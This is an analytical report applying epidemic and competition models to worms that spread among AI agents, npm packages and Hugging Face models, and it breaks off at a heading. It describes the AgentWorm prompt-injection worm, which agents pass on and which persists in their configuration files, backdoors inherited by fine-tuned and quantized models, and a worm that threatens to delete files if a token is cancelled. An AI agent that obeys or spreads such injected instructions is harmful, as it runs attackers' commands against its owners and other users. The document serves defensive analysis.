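Kephart and White were among the first to apply this kind of model to computer viruses, in 1991, according to *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008). They assigned an infection rate to each connection between two computers, so β in their model is that rate times the average number of connections per computer. In their model, an outbreak therefore dies out if the infection rate per connection, divided by the removal rate, is less than one over the average number of connections.

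In the related SIR model, a cleaned host becomes immune. An outbreak above the threshold still grows at first, but then runs short of susceptible hosts and ends. Chakrabarti and colleagues compare SIS to flu and SIR to mumps.

Both models describe averages, and a real outbreak that starts with one host can end by chance even when R is above one. In the SIS model the probability of this is about 1/R, so at an R of 2, about half of all introductions would fail. An established outbreak can also end by chance if every infection clears before it spreads. This will eventually happen in any finite population, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that it could take as long as the age of the universe.

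### The projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model to estimate how AgentWorm would spread among the roughly 40,000 OpenClaw agents then active. They counted time in interaction cycles and assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle (k = 5). They set p, the chance of success, to each language model's overall success rate in their trials, which ranged from 0.40 for Kimi to 0.84 for Minimax.

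The number of contacts and the removal rate are both assumptions. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the instruction was still in every configuration file after five restarts. Agents apparently don't remove it themselves, so any removal would have to come from people or outside software. Zhang and colleagues assumed that such removal clears 5% of infections per cycle, and they also ran a stricter case with 50%.

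The trials gave success rates per contact, but the SIS equation uses continuous rates, so the trial results need converting. If no infections are cleared, one infection becomes 1 + kp infections after a cycle, counting the original and kp new ones. A continuous rate β produces the same growth if β = ln(1 + kp), where ln is the natural logarithm. Similarly, if defenders clear a share c of infections per cycle, the continuous clearing rate is γ = −ln(1 − c).

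For Kimi, kp is 2 and β is ln 3, or 1.10. Clearing 5% per cycle gives a γ of 0.051, so the endemic share is 1 − 0.051/1.10, or 95%. Clearing 50% gives a γ of 0.69 and an endemic share of 37%. The table repeats this calculation for the other models. Its last column is not in the paper but follows from the same equations.

| Model | Success rate | Infected if 5% cleared per cycle | Infected if 50% cleared per cycle | Share to clear per cycle to end the outbreak |
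|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 95% | 37% | 67% |

At 5% clearing, the choice of model hardly affects the final level of infection, even though Minimax accepts the worm twice as often as Kimi. Each infection lasts about 20 cycles, so even a Kimi agent has many chances to pass it on. The reproduction number, β/γ, is between 21 and 32. The paper also uses R0 for kp alone, which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2 but counts only the new infections in a single cycle.

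Clearing half of the infections per cycle slows the outbreak and lowers its endemic level. Starting from one infected Kimi agent, the outbreak would take about 10 cycles to reach half of its endemic level if 5% of infections are cleared per cycle, and about 24 cycles if 50% are cleared, unless it died out by chance first.

### How much clearing would end the outbreak

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent the worm from taking over much of the population. Their own equations imply that it can, if defenders clear enough. The outbreak stops growing when γ equals β:

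−ln(1 − c) = ln(1 + kp)

This is the same as (1 − c)(1 + kp) = 1. In other words, clearing exactly cancels one cycle's growth. Solving for c gives

c = kp/(1 + kp)

If defenders clear more than this share per cycle, the outbreak dies out. The share is 2/3 (67%) for Kimi and 4.2/5.2 (81%) for Minimax. The paper's chart includes one such case, in which the outbreak dies out when defenders clear 50% per cycle. For that case, with one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 0.63, the formula gives a threshold of 39%.

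Whether defenders could manage 67% or 81% depends on how long a cycle lasts. To stay below the threshold, they would have to end the average infection within 0.9 cycles for Kimi and 0.6 for Minimax. If agents met five others a day, defenders would have about 22 hours for Kimi and 15 for Minimax. If agents met five others an hour, defenders would have less than an hour for either, which is too short for owners who check on their agents once a day. Zhang and colleagues' practical conclusion may therefore be right for many agents, but the reason would be that owners respond too slowly, not that cleanup itself is limited.

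The success rates in the projection are probably too low in one respect, because they count only trials in which the harmful command also ran, and an agent can pass the instruction on without running it. Using the rates at which agents passed it on, from 55% for Kimi to 95% for Minimax, raises the required share to between 73% and 83%. The rates are probably too high in another respect, because the trials allowed up to three attempts per victim. The first attempt succeeded against Kimi only 22% of the time, and with one attempt per contact the required share for Kimi would drop to 52%. The number of contacts matters at least as much, because at 20 contacts per cycle even Kimi's required share would rise to 89%.

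The formula also assumes that defenders catch a new infection as readily as an old one. If every infected agent instead completed its five contacts before anyone could clean it, each Kimi agent would cause two new infections, and the outbreak would grow even if defenders later cleaned every agent. The 67% target is useful only if defenders do much of the cleaning before infected agents have made their contacts.

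### Where the assumptions fail

In the SIS equation, an infected host is equally likely to meet any other host, but real contacts tend to be local. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) analyzed virus incidents in a large, stable group of PCs. The viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, which models of local software exchange could explain. In a small circle of users, most contacts are soon with machines that are already infected, even if few machines elsewhere are. Agents that share a few chat channels would also meet the same agents repeatedly, so the projection's five contacts per cycle would soon include fewer uninfected agents than the equation predicts.

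Infected hosts also differ in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an infection among language-model agents that read what other agents had shared. Among agents infected at least 20 time steps or so before the end of a run, 43% infected no one, and the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. Some of this variation would occur by chance. If all the agents were equally infectious and caused an average of one infection each, about 37% would infect no one and the top fifth would cause about half of the infections. With an average of two, however, only 14% would infect no one, so the measured variation is much larger than chance would produce if the average was well above one. When spread is this uneven, an outbreak is more likely to die out early, but it can also grow suddenly once it reaches one of the few agents that many others read.

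A constant β is doubtful too. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted the SIS and SIR equations to the spread of alarm among simulated agents in an evacuation. Neither model could match both phases of the outbreak with a single β and γ. Making the chance of infection depend more steeply on the number of alarmed agents did not help. Alarm differs from malware, but the agents moved freely, which should have suited these equations. The Toronto worm is a closer case, and its count rose roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

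The projection also keeps γ constant, as if defenders learned nothing from the first infections. In practice, one report can prompt defenders everywhere to act. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, found that centralized reporting and response within an organization were an extremely effective defense. Even a late response can reverse an outbreak's growth. Suppose that defenders of Kimi agents cleared 5% of infections per cycle for five cycles, then learned to recognize the worm and cleared 80%. One infection would have grown to about 190 by the fifth cycle. The number would then fall by 40% per cycle, and the outbreak would be almost over ten cycles later without ever reaching the endemic level of 95%.

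This only works if the number of agents cleared per day grows with the outbreak. A team that clears agents by hand can handle only a fixed number per day, however large the outbreak is. It might end an outbreak among 190 agents but make no difference to one among 30,000.

The projection also assumes that a cleaned agent can be reinfected immediately. This is realistic if the owner only deletes the instruction, because the agent still reads the same channels with the same settings. If the owner also turns on sandbox isolation, which stopped AgentWorm completely in the trials, the agent becomes immune to this worm and the SIR model fits better. The outbreak would then end after a single wave. Most owners would probably do something in between, such as blocking one bad link while leaving the agent open to a reworded message.

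Local contacts and defenders who learn would make the real outbreak slower or smaller than projected. Uneven contacts can make it faster or larger, because they lower the threshold for spread.

### Unequal connections

A well-connected host is more likely to catch an infection and also passes it on to more hosts. Because its connections increase spread in both ways, the average number of connections per host doesn't capture its importance.

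In an invented network of 1,000 hosts, ten have 200 connections each and the other 990 have two. The average is 3.98 connections, so Kephart and White's threshold is 1/3.98, or about 0.25. By this threshold, an infection persists if it spreads along each connection at more than a quarter of the removal rate. A later formula divides the average number of connections by the average of the squared number, here about 404, which gives a threshold of about 0.01. An infection could then persist at about one twenty-fifth of the rate the first formula requires. The threshold is lower because about half of all connections lead to one of the ten well-connected hosts.

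Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani extended this argument in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001). They started from records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000, which showed that the viruses persisted for months but infected only a tiny fraction of computers. The uniform SIS model could explain this only if each virus happened to lie just above the threshold, which is very unlikely for so many viruses.

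Their explanation was that the viruses spread over scale-free networks, in which a few hosts have far more connections than the rest, and the highest number of connections per host rises as the network grows. As such a network grows, the average of the squared number of connections per host increases without limit, so the threshold falls toward zero. Any virus, however poorly it spreads, can therefore persist if the network is large enough.

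When some hosts have many more connections than others, a weak infection may persist, but at a very low level. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied a network with an average of six connections per host. If every host had six, an infection would persist only if its rate per connection was above about 0.17 times the removal rate. In their approximate formula for the unequal network, an infection with a rate of 0.1 times the removal rate would settle at 7% of hosts, and one with a rate of 0.05 times the removal rate would settle at about one host in 400. Unequal connections make it harder to eliminate an infection completely, but they do not mean that a weak infection will reach most hosts.

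The result depends on the type of network and on reinfection. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* finds that outbreaks behave as they do in uniform networks if very well-connected hosts are rare enough. Lloyd, who worked on the same question with May, pointed out in eWeek that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model let a host catch the virus more than once. If cleaning made the best-connected hosts immune, they could not keep spreading the virus.

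Chakrabarti and colleagues found that the formula with squared connections was inaccurate for many networks. They derived a threshold for any network, equal to one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists its connections. This eigenvalue measures how strongly infections can multiply as they pass back and forth along the connections. If 10,000 hosts are connected only to one central host, the largest eigenvalue is 100, so the threshold is 0.01. The simple average would give 0.5, and the formula with squared connections would give 0.0002. These differences are large enough to change a decision about how fast defenders need to act.

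#### How concentrated npm is

*Small World with High Risks* (2019) measured the reach of each npm package, meaning the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. In April 2018, npm had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. The average package reached about 230 others, and the top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086.

Reach was even more concentrated among maintainers, because a maintainer's reach combines that of all their packages. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391. Together, 20 maintainers, or one in 10,000, could affect more than half of npm. These 20 were chosen one at a time, by adding whichever maintainer brought the most additional packages within the group's reach. This method doesn't always find the smallest possible group, so fewer than 20 might have been enough.

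Newer figures also show heavy concentration, but they measure different things. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, studied ordinary security flaws in about 1.08 million packages and their dependencies, and found that 23 flaws accounted for half of the cases. Open Source Security (2025) reports that about half of the 13,000 npm packages with over a million monthly downloads have a single maintainer. Commit, a company that sells trust scores for packages, found in its *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026) that seven of the ten most downloaded packages have a single maintainer.

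A worm that needs to steal an account has more accounts to target in a package with ten maintainers than in a package with one, although having a single maintainer is a weakness in other ways, since nobody else may notice a bad release. The share of packages with a single maintainer therefore can't replace the 2018 reach figures, which are more than eight years old.

Even current reach figures would not be enough to calculate npm's threshold for a worm, because dependencies normally carry infection only from a library to the programs that use it. An infection that moved only along dependencies would stop at the last package in each chain. The largest eigenvalue of a network with no loops is zero, so no infection rate would be high enough to sustain an outbreak. Stolen publishing tokens create loops, because a developer who installs an infected library may hold the token for another library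 that the first library's maintainer or other publishers install.

A package worm therefore spreads from one publisher to another through machines that install packages and hold tokens. A popular package reaches more of these machines, so reach is still a rough guide to where a worm could do the most damage, although it doesn't show how many of the machines hold a useful token.

### How fast ChainDrop grew

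The simplest estimate of ChainDrop's growth uses only its start and end. The attacker directly compromised 11 packages, and Likhith counted 444 by 13:20, 225 minutes after the release of the poisoned keyv. Growing from 11 to 444 takes 5.3 doublings, or one every 42 minutes. Starting from ten packages and allowing four hours gives 44 minutes, while starting from keyv alone gives 26 minutes. A doubling time of roughly 45 minutes or less is therefore a fair summary of the whole morning.

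It doesn't describe any particular part of the morning well. The next table uses the times Likhith gives for each group of packages.

| Period on August 4 (UTC) | Total packages at start and end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 to 10:14 | 1 to 12 | 11 minutes |
| 10:14 to 10:37 | 12 to 64 | 10 minutes |
| 10:37 to 10:39 | 64 to 216 | about 1 minute |
| 10:39 to 13:20 | 216 to 444 | 155 minutes |

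The jumps may have been slightly less abrupt than the table shows. Likhith gives only one time for each group, and publishing the 152 packages listed at 10:39 could have taken longer than a minute. The last row also includes 34 packages with no stated time, some of which may have been published earlier. But no reasonable correction would produce a steady curve.

In the SIS model, growth slows because the infection runs short of new hosts. That can't explain the slowdown in the last row, because npm had nearly four million packages in 2023 and ChainDrop reached only about one in 9,000 of them. More likely causes are npm's removals, which began at 10:39, and a shortage of new tokens.

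#### Why stolen tokens cause bursts

The worm spread in two stages, at very different speeds. First, someone had to install an infected package on a machine with a usable token, which might take minutes or hours. The worm could then infect every package the token covered without further human action. The size of each burst of infections therefore depended mainly on the token's permissions rather than on how many packages were already infected.

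Those permissions varied widely. Excluding the attacker's 11 original packages, ChainDrop infected packages in 14 scopes and some packages without a scope. The average was 29 infected packages per scope, but half of the scopes had five or fewer, and ServiceTitan's scope alone accounted for a third of all the packages the worm infected. The same code would have produced a quite different curve if the worm had found ServiceTitan's token an hour earlier or not at all.

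Attackers cause some bursts of releases directly, without the worm. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) traces nine of the 11 original packages, all released within five minutes, to a single change the attacker made in one repository. The May attack on TanStack also began with such a burst.

A smooth curve did fit the spread of the Slammer worm in 2003. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without needing a password or any human action. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports that for about 40 seconds the worm closely followed the standard model, doubling every 8.5 seconds. Unlike ChainDrop, which had only a few large infections, Slammer had a very large number of small, similar ones, so the differences between them averaged out.

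Bursts also make a reproduction number calculated from a package worm's growth unreliable. In the SIS model, R equals one plus the growth rate times the average length of an infection. The poisoned keyv package was available for about 100 minutes. If that was typical, the 42-minute doubling time gives an R of 2.7, but the figures up to 10:39 give more than 9 and the figures after that give 1.4. A defender who used the early figures would expect to need far more drastic measures than one who used the later ones.

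Counting scopes instead of packages removes some of the distortion. If the attacker's original packages count as one group, ChainDrop spread from one group to 15 in 225 minutes, doubling about every 58 minutes. A better model would treat each publisher as a host and draw the number of packages it controls from npm's very uneven distribution of packages per publisher. The rate at which infected packages reach machines with tokens would still be hard to estimate, because npm can track downloads but not whether the downloading machine holds tokens.

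## How infections outlast removal from a hub

Deleting a poisoned package from a hub stops downloads from that hub but leaves all other copies in place, and some of those copies can put the worm back on the hub. In this section, "host" means a computer, except in the parts on agents and models.

### Copies outside the hub

Many companies download npm packages through a mirror, a server of their own that keeps a copy of every package it fetches. This makes builds faster and lets them work even when npm is down. A mirror that fetched a poisoned version before npm removed it may keep supplying that version until someone deletes the mirror's copy.

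Build services also cache files from one build so the next can reuse them. In the May attack on TanStack, a poisoned cache lay unused for eight hours before a normal release picked it up, according to the network company Akamai. Until that release, npm had no bad package to delete.

A lock file that recorded a clean version before an attack protects the project, but one updated during the attack records the bad version. After the takedown, installing that version from npm fails. If a mirror or cache still has it, the install succeeds, and the checksum in the lock file matches because npm calculated it from the poisoned package. Developers can also use lock files to find which projects took the bad version, and The CyberSec Guru (2026) advised them to check theirs immediately after the May wave.

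Infected source code can also survive in copies. Anyone can copy a public GitHub repository into their own account, and GitHub calls this copy a fork. A fork made while the original contained a worm's changes keeps those changes after the original's owner removes them.

### What stays on an infected machine

Uninstalling a package deletes its files, but by then its hidden program has usually run and may have installed something else. Akamai points out that in the May wave, the worm's changes to Claude Code and VS Code settings survived an uninstall. A developer could remove the package, find nothing wrong with the project's dependencies, and still restart the worm by opening the project.

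Stolen tokens remain useful to an attacker even if the owner wipes the machine. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) summarizes guidance on protecting tokens that the US standards agency NIST published in September 2026. Defenders can disable an account or cancel a token and still leave the attacker with access somewhere else, because many connected services accept the same proof of identity. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop took cloud and Docker credentials as well as keys for several hubs. The owner has to replace all of them, and npm can cancel only its own.

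### Instructions that survive a restart

A hub also cannot alter an agent's configuration file. Zhang and colleagues tested how long AgentWorm's instruction stays in that file. They ran 90 trials, ten for each combination of route and harm, and restarted each infected agent five times. The instruction was still in the file after the fifth restart in all 90 trials.

A restart makes the agent reread the file, but nothing in OpenClaw deletes text from it, so the test mainly shows that the model never removed the instruction on its own. With no removals in 90 trials, the true share of agents that would remove it within five restarts is probably no more than about 3%. That estimate applies only to the model tested, presumably Minimax, the study's default and most compliant model. In *Mind Viruses*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did find a similar text in its configuration and delete it.

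On average, the harmful command ran after 90% of restarts in agents infected through a skill, 82% in those infected through a web page and 78% in those infected by direct message. The occasional failures to run give little protection. Even at 78%, if the restarts were independent, only about one agent in 2,000 would get through five of them without running the command.

If ClawHub deleted the malicious skill, agents already infected through it would stop spreading the worm that way, but they would still run the command on most restarts.

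### The Tensorlake release

An attack on Tensorlake's npm package in October 2026 combined several of these ways of surviving removal. Developers use the package to connect their programs to Tensorlake's cloud services and sandboxes for AI applications. It had about 12,000 downloads a week, according to *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026).

At 01:20 UTC on October 7, someone using a maintainer's name added malicious files to Tensorlake's source code on GitHub. The files stayed there for about a day before the project's own automated process built a new version and published it on npm (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026). The published reports do not cover how someone got into the maintainer's account, but the attacker may have used a token stolen in an earlier wave.

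Socket noticed the malicious release of the Tensorlake npm package about 11 minutes after it appeared. Its warning, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026), came out at 02:54 UTC on October 8. Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026) reports that the malicious version was available for only a few hours. People usually download the package about 200 times in three hours, counting all versions, so the number of infected machines was probably small.

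The worm was a variant of ChainDrop and ran during installation. It stole publishing tokens, cloud keys, saved browser passwords and the configuration files of several AI coding tools. It could then add itself to the victim's other packages and publish them, although these reports list no package infected this way. It also wrote startup settings for Claude Code and VS Code into every repository it could change, and stayed on the machine after the owner removed the package.

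The project's real release process had built the package, so it carried a valid provenance attestation, as the TanStack packages had in May. Antipov notes that the attestation confirmed where the build came from but not that the source code was safe. Anyone checking whether a machine was affected therefore had to look at the version number.

#### A threat against cancelling the token

The worm also left a program running in the background on the machine to check every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner cancelled the token, the program ran code supplied by the attackers. That code could delete the user's home folder, so it was in effect a threat against cancelling the token.

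The Hacker News writes that the deletion code was "likely" meant to be destructive, while Cross presents this as fact. The threat is credible because the May worm had the same feature, according to an analysis by the security company Wiz that VentureBeat reported. None of these accounts names a victim who lost files, so it is unclear how often the program deleted them.

#### The order of clean-up

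Owners usually cancel stolen tokens first, because the thief can use them until then, but with this worm, doing so could destroy the owner's files. Antipov relays the advice to disconnect the infected machine and remove the background program before cancelling the tokens. The owner should create new tokens on a clean device and rebuild the affected systems from trusted sources.

Disconnecting the machine before canceling the tokens protects the victim but puts everyone else at some risk. It stops the copy of the worm running there, but the attackers already have the tokens and can use them from their own computers while the owner cleans up. Even an hour's delay could matter if the tokens cover popular packages. A maintainer with a recent backup might reasonably cancel the tokens at once and accept the loss of the machine. So might the owner of a temporary build server, which usually has nothing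 on it worth saving.

According to these accounts, the background program monitored only the GitHub token, so cancelling the npm tokens first might have stopped much of the spread without triggering the deletion. The published advice is to replace all credentials after the clean-up, which is safer if another version of the worm monitors more than one credential. If GitHub cancelled stolen tokens in bulk to protect other users, it could trigger the deletion on machines whose owners did not yet know they were infected.

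Shutting down the attackers' server does not end a campaign like this either. The Tensorlake worm looked up the server's address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, as ChainDrop had done in August, and could use GitHub if the server was unavailable. No company can delete a blockchain record, and the attackers can change it to point to a new server, as they did on the day of the ChainDrop attack. GitHub can delete the repository, but the attackers can create another. Any machine that is still infected can then receive new instructions, so defenders have to clean the machines as well as shut down the server.

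### Models derived from a faulty one

In this part, the host is a model repository. People on Hugging Face often publish modified versions of other people's models. They fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, or quantize it by storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on smaller machines. Each modified version has its own repository, which stays up if the hub deletes the original.

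Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from the information uploaders gave for 1.86 million models. They found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, so about one model in ten was a documented fine-tune. Their counts of longer chains imply that about 41,000 of these models also had a documented grandparent and about 11,000 a great-grandparent. So most documented fine-tunes were only one step from the top of their tree, although a few family lines were almost 40 generations deep when other kinds of derivation are counted too.

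A single model family can still be hard to trace. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 documented derivatives. Eighteen came directly from it, and the other 128 all descended from two of those. If the original had contained a hidden fault, a hub that checked only the direct derivatives would have missed nearly nine in ten of the models that might have inherited it.

#### Whether the fault is inherited

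Whether a model inherits its parent's faults depends on the kind of fault, so a family tree showing where the model came from is not enough to tell. Fine-tuning normally writes a new weights file, which would not contain a command hidden in the old one, but copying the whole repository copies the command too. Python files stored next to the weights can also carry over to a derived model.

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trained into a model's weights and that appears only in response to a particular input. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that fine-tuning usually changes little of the information in the weights, and lists backdoors among the things that can pass to a derived model. It bases this on earlier research and does not measure how often backdoors are passed on.

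The case that backdoors survive is stronger for quantized copies, which made up 13 of Granite's 18 direct derivatives. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a quantized copy of a Mistral model with the original and found a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Most backdoors would probably survive such a small change in weights, although small changes can sometimes alter a model's behavior.

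Nobody appears to have counted how many models on Hugging Face have inherited a backdoor. The family trees give an idea of how far one could spread, but the number of affected models could be much lower.

#### Finding the descendants

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to an earlier study that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Some are originals, but others are derivatives whose uploaders didn't name the parent, so the family trees that Laufer and colleagues reconstructed are incomplete. Warnings also get lost between a parent model and its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's description page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have pages containing phrases typical of automatically generated text.

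modelDNA tries to identify a model's parent from the weights instead. It reads a small part of the file and compares it with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 real models, it named the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated or wrongly suggested parents. The test was small, and the tool can't recognize a model that someone trained only on another model's answers. It could still help a hub draw up a list of models to check after it finds a serious fault.

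A few publishers could make removal much easier or much harder. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing group of accounts that quantize and repackage other developers' models. One of them received 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. If such an account had repackaged a faulty model, many users would keep downloading it after the original was gone. Promptly deleting that one copy would protect all of them.

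### How a clean hub becomes infected again

Woollacott reported that an old Shai-Hulud program returned to npm in September 2026. An infected machine may have preserved it, but someone could also have used the worm's source code, which had been public since May. Machines that stay infected after a hub removes a worm could restart an outbreak.

Suppose npm deletes every poisoned package on the same day, but 200 machines still have the worm and a working publishing token. On each machine, the worm has a 1% chance per day of publishing a new poisoned release, for instance because the token's owner has just logged in to another project. Owners clean a tenth of the infected machines each day. In the table, npm removes every new release before anyone installs it, so the number of infected machines can only fall.

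| Days after npm is clean | Machines still infected | Average number of poisoned releases still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 20 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 0.8 |

A month after the takedown, the chance of at least one more poisoned release would still be about 57%. Anyone watching only npm would have seen no poisoned packages for most of that month and might have concluded that the outbreak was over.

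Suppose instead that each new release infects 12 more machines with usable tokens before npm removes it. On the first day, the 200 machines publish two releases on average and infect 24 machines, while owners clean 20. The number of infected machines grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. Each machine stays infected for ten days on average and publishes 0.1 releases in that time, so the reproduction number, counted by machine, is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The original clean-up of the hub does not change this number, because it doesn't affect how long a machine stays infected or how many others a new release reaches.

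The reproduction number would drop to 0.6 if npm removed new releases early enough to halve the number of machines each infected machine infects, or if owners cleaned a fifth of the infected machines each day instead of a tenth. Faster cleaning would end the outbreak sooner. The number of infected machines would halve about every eight days, compared with every 17 days with earlier removal alone, because the machines that keep the worm alive would be cleaned sooner.

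## Competition and cooperation between populations

Hubs sometimes carry several infections at once. In early June 2026, researchers reported two separate worms on npm, Miasma and IronWorm. Two such populations may hinder each other, help each other or have no effect on each other. Mathematical models cover these cases, and researchers have observed malware removing rival malware since 2003. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe reasoning agents competing on a hub, so anything said about such competition is conjecture. In this section, "host" means a computer unless noted otherwise.

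### What populations could compete for

Two populations compete only if one leaves fewer resources for the other. A vulnerable computer can often carry two infections, so the first competes with the second only if it removes the second or closes the weakness that both use.

Publishing tokens are even easier to share, because a thief only copies them. Two worms can publish with the same token until its owner cancels it, and then both lose it. A conspicuous worm could therefore stop a quieter one without interfering with it directly. Ecologists use the term apparent competition when two species harm each other by attracting the same predator. On a hub, the defenders would be the predator, and the worms' activity would shorten the time before they are noticed.

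Computing power does run out. The Toronto worm's model fits on one large GPU, but two such models might not fit on it together.

Competition also depends on how scarce a resource is. Even ChainDrop left nearly all of npm's packages available to other worms. Tokens that cover a hundred packages are much rarer, and two worms might well depend on the same few.

### The competition equations

Ecologists have described competition between two species with the Lotka–Volterra equations since the 1920s. If x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the two populations, the equations are:

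dx₁/dt = r₁x₁(1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂)/K₁)

dx₂/dt = r₂x₂(1 − (x₂ + a₂₁x₁)/K₂)

Here r is a population's growth rate when the population is small, and K is the size it would reach alone. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how strongly population 2 limits the growth of population 1. If a₁₂ is 2, each member of population 2 limits that growth as much as two members of population 1 would. If a₁₂ is 0, population 2 has no effect on population 1.

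To find out who wins, suppose population 1 has settled at K₁ and a few members of population 2 arrive. Since x₂ is almost zero, the bracket in the second equation becomes 1 − a₂₁K₁/K₂. The newcomers increase if a₂₁K₁ is smaller than K₂ and die out if it is larger. The same test works with the populations swapped. Population 1 therefore excludes population 2 if

a₂₁K₁ > K₂ and a₁₂K₂ < K₁

| Can population 1 grow from small numbers? | Can population 2? | Outcome |
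|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Population 1 excludes population 2 |
| No | Yes | Population 2 excludes population 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Both survive |
| No | No | One excludes the other, depending on their starting numbers |

LibreTexts' open textbook chapter *Lotka-Volterra formulation* warns that many books give a different condition for coexistence, in which each species must inhibit itself more than it inhibits the other. That rule can fail when the two species' carrying capacities, K₁ and K₂, differ.

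### Two viruses on one network

The SIS model extends easily to two worms. Suppose they spread among the same N hosts, and a host with one worm can't catch the other until defenders clean it. Each worm then loses contacts to hosts infected by either one:

dI₁/dt = β₁I₁(1 − (I₁ + I₂)/N) − γ₁I₁

dI₂/dt = β₂I₂(1 − (I₁ + I₂)/N) − γ₂I₂

These are the competition equations with both coefficients equal to 1 and each K equal to that worm's endemic level, N(1 − 1/R). The condition for exclusion reduces to K₁ > K₂, or equivalently R₁ > R₂, so the worm with the higher reproduction number eliminates the other, however small its advantage.

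Prakash, Beutel and colleagues (*Winner Takes All*, 2012) proved that this holds on any connected network with two-way connections, provided the stronger virus could survive on its own. They define a virus's strength as its infection rate per connection times the network's largest eigenvalue, divided by its removal rate. When all hosts meet at random, this is essentially the reproduction number. One of their examples has 1,000 hosts, all connected to one another, and two viruses with strengths of 6 and 4. The numbers below follow from the equations.

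| | Stronger virus | Weaker virus |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 6 | 4 |
| Hosts infected if it spreads alone | 833 | 750 |
| Uninfected hosts it needs to hold steady | 167 | 250 |
| Hosts infected in the end if both spread | 833 | 0 |

The stronger virus keeps spreading until only 167 hosts are uninfected (third row). At that point, each infection by the weaker virus causes only 4 × 0.167 = 0.67 new ones, so the weaker virus dies out. Ecologists have a similar rule. According to LibreTexts' *Interspecific (Two Species) Competition*, when species share one resource, the species that can survive on the least of it outcompetes the others.

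Prakash and colleagues also simulated the contest on real and synthetic networks, including 3,995 parts of the internet and a model of contacts among about 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. The weaker virus gained ground at first and then disappeared.

#### How long exclusion takes

The theorem describes the final state, which may take a long time to reach. Suppose each host infected with worm A infects 1.2 others a day and stays infected for five days on average, while each host infected with worm B infects 12 a day and stays infected for eight hours. Their reproduction numbers are again 6 and 4. If each worm starts on one host out of 1,000, B will hold about 750 in little more than a day. A then grows by only 10% a day and needs about seven weeks to overtake B.

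A could also lose by chance. If it arrived on a single host after B had settled, its reproduction number would be only 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and it would die out about two times in three.

Defenders removed most poisoned releases in the 2026 npm outbreaks within hours or days. The faster worm would probably have infected more packages in that time, even if the slower one would have won eventually. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to which package worm does the most damage.

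Anyone with a copy of a worm's code, such as Shai-Hulud's published code, can also restart the worm after it has died out. In *Domination-time dynamics in susceptible-infected-susceptible virus competition on networks*, van de Bovenkamp, Kuipers and Van Mieghem (2014) simulated a similar process with two equally strong viruses, reinfecting a host whenever one virus was about to disappear. The viruses alternated in dominance, and neither won permanently.

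#### When the weaker one survives

Prakash and colleagues assume that infection by one virus completely blocks the other. Blocking is often only partial, which *Interacting viruses in networks* compares to using both Firefox and Google Chrome. As a rough illustration, if both competition coefficients for the same two viruses were 0.5, they would settle at about 611 and 444 hosts, with some hosts carrying both. The weaker virus survives whenever its coefficient is below 750/833, or about 0.9, so the stronger one eliminates it only if blocking is nearly complete.

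The two viruses may also spread by different routes. Doshi, Mallick and Eun (2021), in *Competing Epidemics on Graphs*, worked out when both persist if they infect the same hosts over different networks. A package worm and an instruction sent between agents could spread among the same developers' computers in this way. The largest eigenvalue is less useful here because, as *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) points out, the virus with the larger one does not necessarily infect more hosts.

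A head start can decide the outcome permanently. Ye and Johansson (2021), in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, showed that for any network size, there are networks on which either virus can win, depending on where each starts. This can't happen under Prakash and colleagues' assumptions, which require every host to respond to a given virus in the same way.

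The first assumption mostly does not hold for the publicly described npm worms, because the published analyses do not describe them closing a machine to other worms. The models therefore give little reason to expect one npm worm to drive out another.

### Malware that removed its rivals

Some malware does attack its competitors. The contests below are observed, but their effect on the losing side is usually hard to measure.

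#### Welchia, Netsky and Hajime

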